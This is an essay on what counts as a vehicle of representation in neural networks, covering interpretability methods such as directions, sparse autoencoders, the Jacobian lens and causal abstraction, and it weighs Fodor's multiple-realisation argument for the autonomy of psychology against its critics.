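A layer has infinitely many directions, and activity along many of them will correlate with something. Suppose a layer has two neurons, both with an activation of 1 for French and 0 for English, and the next layer applies weights (1, 0) to them. A researcher could identify the language perfectly from the second neuron, but changing that neuron's activation would not affect the output, because its weight is 0. Activity along its axis carries information about the language, but it is not a vehicle under the same-treatment rule, because the system treats all its values alike.

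A direction in a layer's activation space qualifies as a vehicle only if earlier processing moves the layer's state along it in step with some property and later processing responds to that movement. A direction along which the state never moves represents nothing, even if a later neuron is sensitive to it. Showing that nothing reads a direction requires checking the whole network. In a transformer, a layer near the end can read what an early layer wrote to the residual stream, and an attention head can carry that information to a later position in the text.

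### Circles and dictionary elements

Cyclic properties, such as the day of the week, don't fit on a line. If a network arranged the days from Sunday to Saturday along one direction, Saturday and Sunday would be at opposite ends, even though they are consecutive days. It could instead place day d on a circle, at the point (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)). It could then find the day three days later by rotating the state three sevenths of a turn, whatever the starting day. Engels and colleagues (2024) found circular arrangements of days and months in language models, and showed by intervention that models use such circles for this kind of calculation.

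When a network's states for the seven days lie on a circle, position on the circle is a better candidate for the vehicle than the two directions that define its plane. Two directions can always describe a circle, so the numbers alone don't require a new kind of vehicle, but the directions are a poor guide to what the network does. The cosine is the same for day 1 and day 6. The sine is different for all seven days, but moving on by one day raises it in some cases and lowers it in others. Most points in the plane also stand for no day. The centre (0, 0) is the average of all seven, and a researcher who moved a state in a straight line from one day towards another would pass through points that the network may never use. Researchers can test whether the network treats the state as a position on the circle by rotating it by a seventh of a turn and checking whether every answer moves on by one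 day.

A vehicle might also be a process. Some networks contain loops, so their activity keeps changing after the input arrives and then settles. Shea suggests that the vehicles in such networks are *attractors*, patterns of change that activity tends towards from many starting points. The momentary states along the way would then be realisers.

The elements of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary have the linear form by design, and they are convenient candidates because the method finds thousands of them without researchers specifying what to look for. But the autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct activations accurately with few coefficients, regardless of what later layers do, so it may devote an element to a large variation that later layers don't use and miss a small one that changes the output. If the network uses a circle, the dictionary may split it into several elements, each covering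 one arc. Two dictionaries for the same layer can also contain different elements. A dictionary element is therefore best understood as a hypothesis about a vehicle, which researchers still have to test by intervention.

### Picking out vehicles by what they do

The candidates so far all start from the form of a layer's activity, but Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, start from its effects. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they ask whether a language model has internal states that play a role similar to the shared workspace in *global workspace theory*. According to this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that mostly run separately, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a workspace that many of these processes can read.

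To find them, they computed how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect the model's final state, at the same position in the text and at later ones. The result is a matrix of derivatives, called a *Jacobian*, and they averaged it over positions and a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

They then multiplied J by the model's fixed matrix for converting final states into logits. Each row of the product is a direction corresponding to one entry in the model's vocabulary, such as "spider". On average, activity along this direction makes the model more likely to produce the word, now or later. The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to produce a word from the state's effects in a single context. The method is called the Jacobian lens, and its directions can be called lens vectors.

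The vocabulary has more entries than the layer has dimensions, so one can build any state from enough lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of states one can build from only a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, in non-negative amounts. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 lens vectors were typically active at once, and together they accounted for no more than a tenth of the variation in a layer's activity.

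Lens vectors should affect the model's output by construction, but their effect on its reasoning is more surprising. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the state lay along the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. The answer changed to 6. Across fifty questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the correct answer for the new concept in 54% of trials in the small model Haiku 4.5, and in 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

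Exchanging the animals' lens vectors may change the answer only because the vector for "ant" contains some of the direction for "6". To check, Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers' lens vectors, and made both kinds of exchange at various layers. Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model used the animal before it had computed the number of legs.

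They also tested whether any direction for a concept would work as well as its lens vector. They built a representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging the model's states over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They then split this representation into a part within the J-space, with about 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. Exchanging the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%, so most of its effect had passed through the J-space. Methods that judge a set of directions by how much of the activity it reconstructs could therefore undervalue the J-space part, which held little of the variance but had the larger effect on the answer.

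Another experiment used passages in Spanish. Exchanging the lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" changed the language that the model named, and when the model was asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into it. The lens vector for "Spanish" was active at similar rates in all these tasks over eight passages, but exchanging it affected only some of them. It is a vehicle for the processes that name the language or draw inferences from it. A different internal state must keep the text in Spanish.

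Line length is an even clearer case of two vehicles with one content. When the model continued a passage with lines of about 46 characters, it broke its own lines in the right place. No number was active in the lens, and swapping numbers there had no effect. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently carries the length in one form for formatting and converts it to another to report it.

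Different processes can sometimes use the same lens vector. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the lens vector for "France" with the one for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, each answer changed to match. Over sixteen such kinds of question, about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It failed mostly where the original concept's lens vector was already weak, and it worked particularly badly for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions it uses for them may not match those of the number words. The researchers acknowledge that the lens can only find concepts that have a single entry in the vocabulary, and they regard it as an approximation to the states that actually have the role.

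Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped to develop workspace theory, comment on the findings in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They say the report was still changing while they corresponded with Anthropic, partly in response to their questions. Outside researchers cannot repeat these interventions on Claude, because its weights are not public. They can apply the lens to open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* goes through a small example. Identifying vehicles does not require the comparison with consciousness, because a state can carry a content and guide processing whether or not anything is conscious of it.

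### Is there a separate state to do the causing?

Anyone who proposes one of these candidates assumes that a network has distinct states with distinct effects. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) challenged this in *Connectionism, Eliminativism, and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They were mainly concerned with beliefs, including remembered ones that a person isn't thinking about at the moment. In everyday psychology, beliefs are separate states that have contents and cause behaviour. If a woman believes that a shop sells bread and also that her friend works there, it makes sense to ask which belief made her go in, since one of them may have played no part.

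Suppose a network with a single output neuron should give 1 if an animal has fur and 0 if it doesn't. The input is (1, 1) for dogs and (1, −1) for fish. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) give the right answers, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Both weights contribute to both answers, so neither stores the fact about dogs on its own. Training the network to answer 1 for fish as well requires changing both weights, to (1, 0), although only one "belief" changes.

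When the same weights store many facts, it is hard to see what it could mean for one stored fact to cause an answer while another plays no part. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works this way, there are no beliefs of the kind everyday psychology describes, a view called *eliminativism*.

Shea rejects eliminativism about networks, partly by attacking the microfeatural assumption that every hidden neuron must have a content. Those contents would be strange disjunctions that resemble nothing in everyday psychology, whereas clusters seem to have familiar contents, such as "vowel" and "consonant". He admits that researchers may have found familiar properties because they looked for them, and that more networks would have to be studied.

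He also considers whether clusters can cause anything, given that the particular activations already determine what the next layer does. He answers that the same puzzle arises wherever two sciences describe one system at different levels, so it isn't an objection to clusters in particular. An input activates a cluster, which activates an output, and this is a higher-level causal explanation, as it would be for any other computer.

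These replies work best for active states. While the network processes a picture, its hidden state falls into a particular cluster, which can explain the output. An inactive memory exists only in the weights, so it has no position in activation space. Shea also describes a network's clustering of its inputs as a property of the whole system. Clusters therefore distinguish separate causes among a network's current states, but its stored knowledge may be as inseparable as Ramsey and colleagues thought.

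Experiments on language models strengthen the case for active states. When the model continued the passage in Spanish, the lens vector for "Spanish" was present but didn't keep the model writing in that language. When the model named the language, the same vector determined the answer. Researchers used interventions to distinguish a state that is merely present from one that causes the output, in a network whose knowledge is spread over its weights. The experiment doesn't separate one stored fact from another. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changes which animal the model represents, but the link between ants and six legs remains somewhere in the weights with everything else the model has learned.

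The table applies the four requirements to each candidate. For most of them, whether they capture the mechanism depends on how the rest of the network uses them, not on their form alone.

| Candidate | Abstracts from weights and activations | Captures the mechanism | Can be shared between networks | Helps explain success on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | Little, since each pattern across the layer counts as different | Plausibly, where a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron | Rarely | Only if the neuron tracks one relevant property |
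| Clusters | Yes, most fully in the radical version | Yes, if the next layer treats the states in a cluster alike | Yes, even with layers of different sizes | Yes, if new inputs in the cluster share its property |
| Directions | Yes, since activity along other directions can vary | Only if later processing reads them | Yes, if one matches them by role and not by coordinates | Yes, if they track the same property in new inputs |
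| Circles and other curved shapes | Yes, since only the position on the shape counts | Only if later processing uses the shape | Yes, if one compares shapes and not coordinates | Yes, when one operation works for every position |
| Dictionary elements | Yes | Training doesn't ensure it, so it needs a test | Uncertain, since researchers usually train a dictionary on one network | Only if they track the same property in new inputs |
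| Lens vectors | Yes, through averaging over many contexts | Yes for reporting and some reasoning, but not for fluent continuation | Probably, since similar exchanges worked in three Claude models | Partly, since one vector can serve many different questions |

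## The argument for the autonomy of psychology, and what it needs in a network

Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. Millikan's *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* uses this rule to show how easily one science can be reduced to another. Baking soda is sodium bicarbonate, sour things contain hydrogen ions, and chemistry explains why the two together release carbon dioxide, the gas in the bubbles. The cook's rule follows from these chemical facts.

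If neuroscientists could do the same for psychology, explanations by vehicles might be a stopgap until someone had described the realisers. Jerry Fodor gave the best-known argument that they can't. *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* defends vehicles on similar grounds, arguing that they capture generalisations we would miss if we looked only at neurons.

### Fodor's premises

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, starts from a strict definition of reduction. Suppose a law of some higher-level science states that S₁ brings about S₂. To reduce it, we need two *bridge laws*, which match S₁ and S₂ with physical kinds P₁ and P₂, and a physical law that connects those kinds:

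S₁ → S₂, where S₁ ↔ P₁, S₂ ↔ P₂ and P₁ → P₂

Fodor uses "kind" to mean, roughly, a class of things that figures in laws. The many events in which something moves to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower don't form a kind, because no law applies to them for that reason.

Fodor's main example is Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. People spend the coins that contain less precious metal and hoard the others. Every monetary exchange is a physical event, but some involve strings of shell beads, others banknotes, and others signing a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be a long list joined by "or", and a bridge law would also have to cover every exchange that *could* take place. Fodor writes that it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if all these events turned out to share a physical kind.

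He thinks that psychology is probably in the same position. Nervous systems may achieve one psychological end by many neurological means, and a computer might have the same psychology as a person with no neurons at all. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. Psychology has generalisations that support predictions, including predictions about cases that nobody has observed.
2. The kinds in these generalisations are multiply realised.
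3. The realisers of such a kind do not form a kind of their own at the lower level. Only a *disjunction*, a list of the form "P₁ or P₂ or P₃", covers them all.
4. Lower-level laws can replace a psychological generalisation only if its kinds correspond to lower-level kinds.

Therefore, lower-level laws cannot replace the generalisations of psychology.

The conclusion is compatible with every mental event being a physical event with a physical explanation. If S₁ has two realisers, one physical law may explain how the first brings about S₂, and a different law may explain how the second does, but no single physical law covers both. Fodor doubts that joining the two laws with "or" would produce a law. For example, it is a law that sunlight causes green plants to make carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat, but it is not a law that sunlight on green plants or friction causes carbohydrates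 or heat.

### Can such different realisers support induction?

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, grants premises 2 and 3 and uses them against premise 1. He compares pain with jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade, found them all green, and then learn that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about the colour of nephrite, so they should stop regarding "Jade is green" as well confirmed.

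Philosophers call a generalisation *projectible* if the cases observed so far are a reason to expect the same of the next one. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, illustrates Kim's point with the records of 50,000 arthritis patients whom ibuprofen has helped. Each patient also has the property "has arthritis or lupus". If generalisations about that property were projectible, the records would support the claim that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, although they contain no information about lupus.

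Suppose pain has one realiser in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. Given the laws of nature, a creature is in pain exactly when it has one of the three. Kim asks why pain should be a scientific kind if the disjunction of its realisers is not. Psychologists may have confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious, but they do so because of how human brains are wired. Martian brains are wired differently, so the human evidence is no reason to expect the same of Martians.

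He also argues from causation. Each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it. Sciences classify things by their causal powers, so pains with different realisers belong to different scientific kinds.

On this view, psychology divides into separate sciences, one for each type of physical structure. Each can be *locally reduced*, with bridge laws that hold only for humans, say, or only for reptiles. Millikan likewise thinks that if psychological kinds are multiply realised, the psychologies of humans, apes, Martians and robots must be different sciences. Kim adds that a science of human psychology is possible only because people's brains happen not to differ much in the ways that matter.

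Fodor later replied that jade differs from pain because only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, whereas the list of possible realisers of pain is open. Block doesn't think this helps, since an open list seems an even worse basis for induction than a closed one.

Block's own reply is that the realisers of a psychological kind are unlikely to be a random assortment. Teacups can think and talk in Disney films, but in reality the laws of nature restrict what can do so. Block calls this the Disney principle. Natural selection, learning and deliberate design also push systems with the same task towards similar solutions. We should therefore expect some generalisations, but not all, to carry over to systems that are built differently.

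Block cites work by the psychologist Roger Shepard on how animals generalise. The probability that an animal will treat a new stimulus like a familiar one falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between them in an abstract space of similarity. This holds for pigeons seeing colours and for people hearing Morse code. Shepard also showed that, given a few simple assumptions about a creature's needs and environment, a good engineer would build this exponential curve into it. It would be reasonable to expect the same curve in the next species tested.

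Some facts about pain are unlikely to generalise across different nervous systems. During the Second World War, pilots in unpressurised planes felt pain from old dental work done without a local anaesthetic. The pain seems to have come from stimulation in the nose and sinuses, and evolution is unlikely to have selected for it, so a creature with a different nervous system would probably not have it. Block concludes that kinds are relative and come in degrees, because a class can support induction about some properties but not others.

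I think this answers Kim, but it somewhat weakens premise 3. The more alike the realisers are, the better they support induction, and the harder it is to deny that they have a lower-level kind in common. Fodor needs realisers that are alike in what they do and how they are organised, but not alike in the terms of the lower-level science. This is plausible if that science is chemistry, but may be less so if the lower-level science already describes how a system is organised.

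### Comparing minds and brains at the same grain

Fodor's second premise says that psychological kinds are multiply realised. Figdor uses "realisation" only for actual cases and "realisability" for both actual and possible ones, such as extraterrestrials. She notes that many critics say philosophers still argue for multiple realisation in existing creatures mainly by intuition and analogy.

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that these intuitions come from an unfair comparison, in which philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brains in fine detail. For example, philosophers have said that a human and an octopus can both be hungry although their brains are very different, counting as hunger whatever makes an animal look for food. The two animals also differ psychologically when described in fine detail, because they look for different foods in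 different ways, and neuroscientists often find corresponding brain areas in different species when they describe brains coarsely. Bechtel and Mundale expect mental states and brain states to match one to one when both are described at the same level of detail.

They support this with the practice of neuroscience. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas. He compared 55 species of mammal and gave the same number to areas that he thought corresponded across species. Brain-imaging researchers average results over many people, and the average would show no clear signal if each brain did the task in a different place.

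Bechtel and Mundale's most useful example shows how knowledge of the brain can change psychology. In the early 1980s, Ungerleider and Mishkin drew on studies of monkeys with brain damage to distinguish two visual pathways, one for identifying objects and the other for locating them. Bechtel and Mundale think psychologists would probably not have proposed this division from behaviour alone. Someone who took premise 2 as permission to ignore the brain would have missed it. In a later version of the paper (1999), they make the point more generally, calling scepticism about the value of neuroscience misguided.

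Critics have questioned both the evidence and the idea of grain. *Testing Multiple Readability* argues that similarities between related species are the wrong evidence, since the species may share a brain structure only because their common ancestor had it. Traits that evolved independently would be a better test because they could show whether there is more than one way to do the same job. *What is "the grain problem"?*, a blog post, accepts that vision, colour vision and three-colour vision are increasingly fine psychological categories, but says it is unclear what the corresponding scale for brains would be.

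There is also a danger of making multiple realisation impossible by definition, because whenever two brains differ, someone could describe their mental states finely enough to make those differ too. Bechtel and Mundale partly avoid this by saying that the right grain of description depends on the purpose of the comparison. If so, one has to settle what a psychological category is supposed to explain before looking at the realisers.

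### Which differences count?

Two things can differ physically without being two ways of doing the same job. *Multiple Realizations* (Shapiro, 2000) gives the example of a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design. They remove corks in exactly the same way, since both metals are rigid enough and nothing else about them matters here. A corkscrew that the user pulls and one with levers are better candidates for two ways of removing a cork.

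He then argues that a kind isn't multiply realised if its realisers all do their job in the same way, but that if they do it in different ways, they may have little in common beyond the job itself. All corkscrews remove corks, for example, but this follows from what the word means and is not a discovery. The argument resembles Kim's objection, though *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* notes that Shapiro hoped to protect the special sciences from the consequences of his view. Block's reply applies here as well, because systems that do the same job in different ways may still share properties that the job favours.

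In *The Multiple Realization Book*, Polger and Shapiro (2016) turn the first half of the dilemma into a test. Two systems are a case of multiple realisation if

1. a higher-level classification puts them in the same kind,
2. a lower-level classification puts them in different kinds,
3. the features that separate them at the lower level are among those that make them count as the same at the higher level, and
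4. the lower-level difference is not just the basis of a variation that the higher-level classification already recognises.

The third condition excludes the colour of a corkscrew, because colour isn't part of what makes something a corkscrew. The fourth excludes ordinary individual differences. One person may see more sharply than another because their retinas differ, but the psychology of vision already includes differences in sharpness, so the two retinas are not two ways of having the *same* eyesight.

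Networks A and B, in which B's hidden layer is a rotated copy of A's, meet the first two conditions if the higher-level kind is "has a state that makes the next layer detect French" and the lower-level kinds are patterns over neurons. They seem to fail the third as long as the next layer takes the state directly as input, because that layer's sum doesn't depend on which neurons carry which part of the state.

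Two more hypothetical networks, C and D, also detect French. C relies on accented letters, while D relies on common short words such as "et" and "dans". These features make each network's state respond to French, so they meet the third condition. They are also different methods rather than different degrees of one ability, so they meet the fourth. C and D would give the same answer for most French texts, but C would fail on French typed without accents.

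### Does reduction require matching kinds?

Even if psychological kinds are multiply realised, one can reject premise 4. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* lists Richardson, Bickle and Sober among those who deny that reduction requires identifying kinds at one level with kinds at another. In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Sober distinguishes the claim that physics can explain every event a special science can explain from the claim that physics can explain every special-science law. He criticises the argument for the widespread view that multiple realisation refutes both claims.

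If physicists can explain each way in which S₁ brings about S₂, they have arguably explained the law, even if the explanation has several parts. Block thinks that whether to call this a reduction is partly a choice of words. But an explanation in several parts doesn't show what the cases have in common, so we couldn't use it to predict what would happen with a new realiser.

Block repeats an example from Hilary Putnam. A rigid round peg one inch across will not go through a square hole whose diagonal is one inch. The hole's sides are only about 0.71 inches long, so geometry and rigidity are enough to explain why the peg doesn't fit. The same explanation applies to pegs made of wood, metal or glass. A description of every particle in a wooden peg would apply only to that peg, but it could also explain why the peg is rigid and why it crumbles when hit hard enough. Which explanation is better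 depends on what we want to know.

### Functional analyses and sketches of mechanisms

Psychologists often explain an ability by dividing it into simpler ones rather than by looking for laws. Philosophers call this *functional analysis*. For example, psychologists might explain how someone remembers a telephone number by saying that one process stores the digits briefly and another repeats them silently. This explains the ability without describing any neurons.

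Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience*, argue that such an analysis is an incomplete sketch of a mechanism. A full explanation would identify the parts of the system, what they do and how their organisation produces the ability. If a psychologist says that a process stores digits, something in the brain must store them. Until researchers identify it, they may know only how the system *could* work. A computer can also store and repeat digits, but perhaps not in the way a person does.

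On their view, psychologists and neuroscientists describe the same mechanisms, and psychology isn't autonomous. For example, an account of vision with a single process for identifying and locating objects might have fitted the behavioural data, but knowledge of the brain's two visual pathways showed that it was probably wrong.

In *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, Weiskopf (2011) defends models that don't map neatly onto parts of the brain. In a model of how people learn categories, for example, people might compare each new object with remembered examples and pay more attention to some features than others. The brain may have no separate part for attention to shape, but the model can still explain why people make certain mistakes and predict what they will do if an experimenter changes the examples. Weiskopf thinks this makes it a genuine explanation, not just a summary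 of the data or a sketch that neuroscientists have to complete.

Fodor partly agrees with Piccinini and Craver. He thought that the purpose of reduction was to describe the physical mechanisms by which events conform to the laws of the special sciences. He denied only that this requires the kinds in those sciences to match physical kinds. They disagree about whether a psychological explanation is incomplete until someone describes those mechanisms.

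Calling an explanation incomplete requires a standard of completeness. An account of neurons leaves out molecules, and an account of molecules leaves out atoms. If leaving out a lower level always made an explanation incomplete, neuroscience would consist of sketches too. Mechanists can answer that an explanation needs only the details relevant to what it explains. This seems right, but then a cognitive model might already include all the relevant details. Mechanists can also allow a part to be spread over many neurons, which would make some of Weiskopf's models count as mechanisms. The remaining question is which lower-level details make a difference to the behaviour in each particular case.

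### Autonomy without multiple realisation

Woodward (2021), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, bases autonomy on this question. Let X be one or more higher-level variables, Y the lower-level variables, and E the effect that we want to explain. Y is *conditionally irrelevant* to E given X if

- changing X by intervention can change E,
- changing Y by intervention can also change E, and
- once X is fixed, further changes in Y that are compatible with its value make no difference to E.

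A gas in a closed container is a standard example. Its pressure depends on the motion of its molecules, and would rise if they all sped up. But given the amount of gas, its volume and its temperature, the positions and speeds of particular molecules make almost no further difference to the pressure. We can leave them out of an explanation of the pressure, even though they realise it.

To illustrate the definition, suppose a small network has a layer of two neurons with activations h₁ and h₂. The next layer computes x = 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂, and x determines the output.

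| State (h₁, h₂) | x = 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ | h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 1.0) | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0 |
| (1.0, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| (0.6, 1.0) | 0.8 | −0.4 |

The individual activations matter, since raising h₁ from 0.2 to 0.6 turns the first state into the last and raises x to 0.8. But the first three states all give the same output, because x is 0.6 in each. An explanation of the output can therefore mention x and leave out the two activations.

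The example needs only one network, not two different kinds of system such as humans and Martians. The first three states realise the same value of x, but they hardly count as different kinds of realiser, and they would probably fail Polger and Shapiro's test. The higher-level variable also doesn't have to figure in a law that holds for other systems. This makes Woodward's notion of autonomy weaker than Fodor's and easier to defend against Kim. Even if pain divided into human pain and reptile pain, a psychologist could still explain human behaviour by human pain and leave out any neural details that made no further difference to it.

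Conditional irrelevance is relative to an effect. If another part of the network computes h₁ − h₂, the first three states will affect that part differently, and fixing x will not be enough to predict what it does. The irrelevance may also hold only approximately, or only over a limited range. Causal abstraction, which compares interventions on a network with interventions on a simpler algorithm, makes conditional irrelevance precise enough to test.

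X meets the third condition trivially if it has a different value for every lower-level state, because then nothing in Y can vary while X is fixed. This happens when a rotation converts the activations of network A into those of network B. The rotation keeps all the information, but a higher-level explanation is useful only if it leaves some out.

Conditional irrelevance also doesn't imply that lower-level explanations fail. Someone could compute the output from h₁ and h₂, or the pressure from the molecules. Woodward claims that we lose nothing by leaving out these details if we only want to explain the effect in question.

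### What is different about a network

Researchers can read a network's weights and activations, so they cannot base an argument for the autonomy of psychology on ignorance of the lower level. Fodor rejected that basis even for brains. He held that we would still need psychology if brains were on the outside of the body, because neuroscience does not contain the kinds that psychology requires.

He also said that even if we could see into brains, we wouldn't know what to look for, because we lack a theory that connects neurological events with psychological ones. Researchers who have all the weights of a language model are in much the same position. They can compute what the model will do, but this doesn't tell them which patterns in the computation matter.

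The second difference is that copies of a deployed model usually have identical weights. A million people may be using one language model at once, but its copies resemble each other far more closely than any two human brains do. The copies are therefore not a case of multiple realisation at the level of weights.

This makes Kim's local reductions more attractive. He admitted that if brains differed so much that each type of structure had only a few members, it might not be worthwhile to study their neural realisers separately. A widely used language model is an extremely narrow type of structure with very many instances, so researchers could reasonably study its realisers even if their findings applied to no other model. But developers replace their models often, and the next one will have different weights, so generalisations about vehicles would be more useful if they carried over to new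 models.

The same weights can produce different activations on different inputs, so "French" may have one realiser when a model processes a poem and another when it processes a recipe. Kim allows for such variation within a single system. Whether it is multiple realisation depends on whether the activations perform the same function in different ways or just accompany different texts.

A third difference is that the lower level of a network is already computational. Block notes that a glitch in a program can explain an error on any computer that runs the program, but if vibration causes the error, the explanation has to mention the hardware. In this example, Fodor's argument separates the program from the machine. In a neural network, however, the weights and the features both belong to the program. The argument therefore supports explaining a network by its weights rather than its chips,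 but it doesn't follow that we should explain the network by its features rather than its weights.

The usual contrast between a tidy higher-level kind and an untidy list of realisers may disappear as well. In network A, the layer is in its "French" state when h₁ is greater than 0.5. In network B, it is in that state when 0.71h₁ + 0.71h₂ is greater than 0.5. This looks like a list with two unrelated entries, but one formula covers both:

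w · h > 0.5

Here h is the hidden state and w the next layer's weights. The formula uses only lower-level terms and covers infinitely many activation patterns without listing them. A defender of Fodor could object that the formula describes the role, "whatever moves the next layer far enough", and not what fills it. But in a network the role itself is mathematical, so it is much less clear where the higher-level vocabulary begins than it is in psychology.

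When researchers find a direction that is active for French, they have found something like a bridge law between a represented property and the activations of one network. The more they succeed, the less reason there is to say, as Fodor does, that the lower level has no corresponding kind. Their explanation might lose the autonomy that Fodor wanted but keep the kind that Woodward describes, because it could still leave out activity in every other direction.

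Finally, psychology had many experimental generalisations before philosophers asked whether they were autonomous, whereas interpretability has few about features. Researchers can often show that changing a feature changes a model's answer to certain questions, but this is narrower than a generalisation like Shepard's, which covers different species, senses and tasks. Without such generalisations, Fodor's argument would have nothing to apply to, though an explanation of a single answer by a single feature could still meet Woodward's conditions.

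### What would have to be true of networks

Each premise of Fodor's argument turns into a claim about networks that researchers could in principle test.

1. **There are generalisations over features that support prediction.** They would have to hold for inputs other than the ones that researchers used to find the features, and say what would happen if someone changed a feature. For a psychology of one model, they would have to hold across tasks and contexts. For anything like a general psychology of networks, they would also have to hold for models with different weights, and preferably different designs.

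2. **Different realisers fill the same role.** It is not enough for two networks to have different weights, or for their activations to look different neuron by neuron. They would have to fill the role in different ways, as C and D do, and the differences would have to pass Polger and Shapiro's test. Researchers would need to describe both levels at a grain suited to what they want to explain, and choose it before they see whether the realisers match.

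3. **The realisers form no lower-level kind.** It would have to be impossible to cover them with a reasonably simple condition on weights and activations. If a rotation or some other simple transformation maps one network's states onto another's, the realisers have more in common than Fodor's argument allows. They would also have to be alike enough in other respects for generalisations about one network to support predictions about another, or Kim's objection would apply.

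4. **Lower-level laws cannot replace the generalisations.** Since anyone with the weights can calculate a network's output, the claim can't be that the lower level fails to determine what happens. It would have to be that an account in terms of weights and activations misses a pattern that the features reveal, such as one that would let us predict how an unfamiliar network will behave.

Woodward's version requires less. Within a single network, changing a feature must change the output, and changing everything else while the feature stays fixed must make little or no difference to the output. Anyone who defends an explanation this way must specify the output and the range of inputs and changes over which the claim is supposed to hold.

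## Testing whether lower-level detail can be ignored

To test for Woodward's conditional irrelevance in a real network, a researcher has to read a feature's value off the network's state and change it without disturbing anything else. Causal abstraction provides a way to do both. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) developed it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability in *Causal Abstraction*. They ask when an explanation simpler than the full list of weights and activations is faithful to the network.

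### Matching an algorithm to a network

The simpler explanation is an algorithm with a few variables and a rule for computing each one from others. A network has the same form but many more variables, since each neuron computes its activation from other activations. In both, one can set a variable to a chosen value and recompute everything that depends on it.

An *alignment* connects the two. It assigns each variable in the algorithm a separate group of neurons, and a map that translates the group's activations into a value of the variable. Some neurons may belong to no group, in which case the algorithm ignores them. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the alignment covers,

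translation of (network's state after i) = algorithm's state after (translation of i)

Suppose a network compares two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. One neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both neurons are at 0 if the inputs are equal, and the pair is at (1, 0) or (0, 1) if they differ. An algorithm for this comparison needs only one variable, with the values "same" and "different", so the map translates both (1, 0) and (0, 1) as "different". These are two realisers of one value, and the abstraction holds only if the rest of the network responds to both in the same way.

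Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable. They illustrate the last with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. Merging the shades into "red" removes a distinction that doesn't affect whether the bird pecks.

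Activations can take infinitely many values, so researchers usually test an alignment with *interchange interventions*. They run the network on a *base* input, but give one variable the value it has on a different *source* input. They make the same exchange in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of exchanges for which the outputs agree. If the base and source are always the same input, the exchanges change nothing, and the score only measures how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Activation patching makes the exchange in the network alone, without using an algorithm to predict the new output.

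Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. Each of the four objects can have one of three shapes, so there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. This gives 6,561 combinations of a base input with one source input, and 531,441 of a base input with two source inputs, one for each intermediate result. The network and the algorithm gave the same output for every combination. For larger networks, researchers have to test a sample of the combinations.

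### A sum in three neurons

Suppose an algorithm adds three numbers by first computing S = a + b and then S + c. A network does the same task with three hidden neurons:

h₁ = a + 2b, h₂ = b, h₃ = c

output = h₁ − h₂ + h₃

The output is always a + b + c, so the network and the algorithm give the same answers. To test whether anything in the network corresponds to S, we can take the base input (1, 2, 3), for which the output is 6, and the source input (4, 0, 5), for which S is 4. If we set S to 4 and keep the base's c, the algorithm predicts 4 + 3 = 7.

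| What we take from the source | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| h₁ | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| h₂ | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Both h₁ and h₂ | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| h₁ − h₂, with h₁ + h₂ unchanged | 5.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 |

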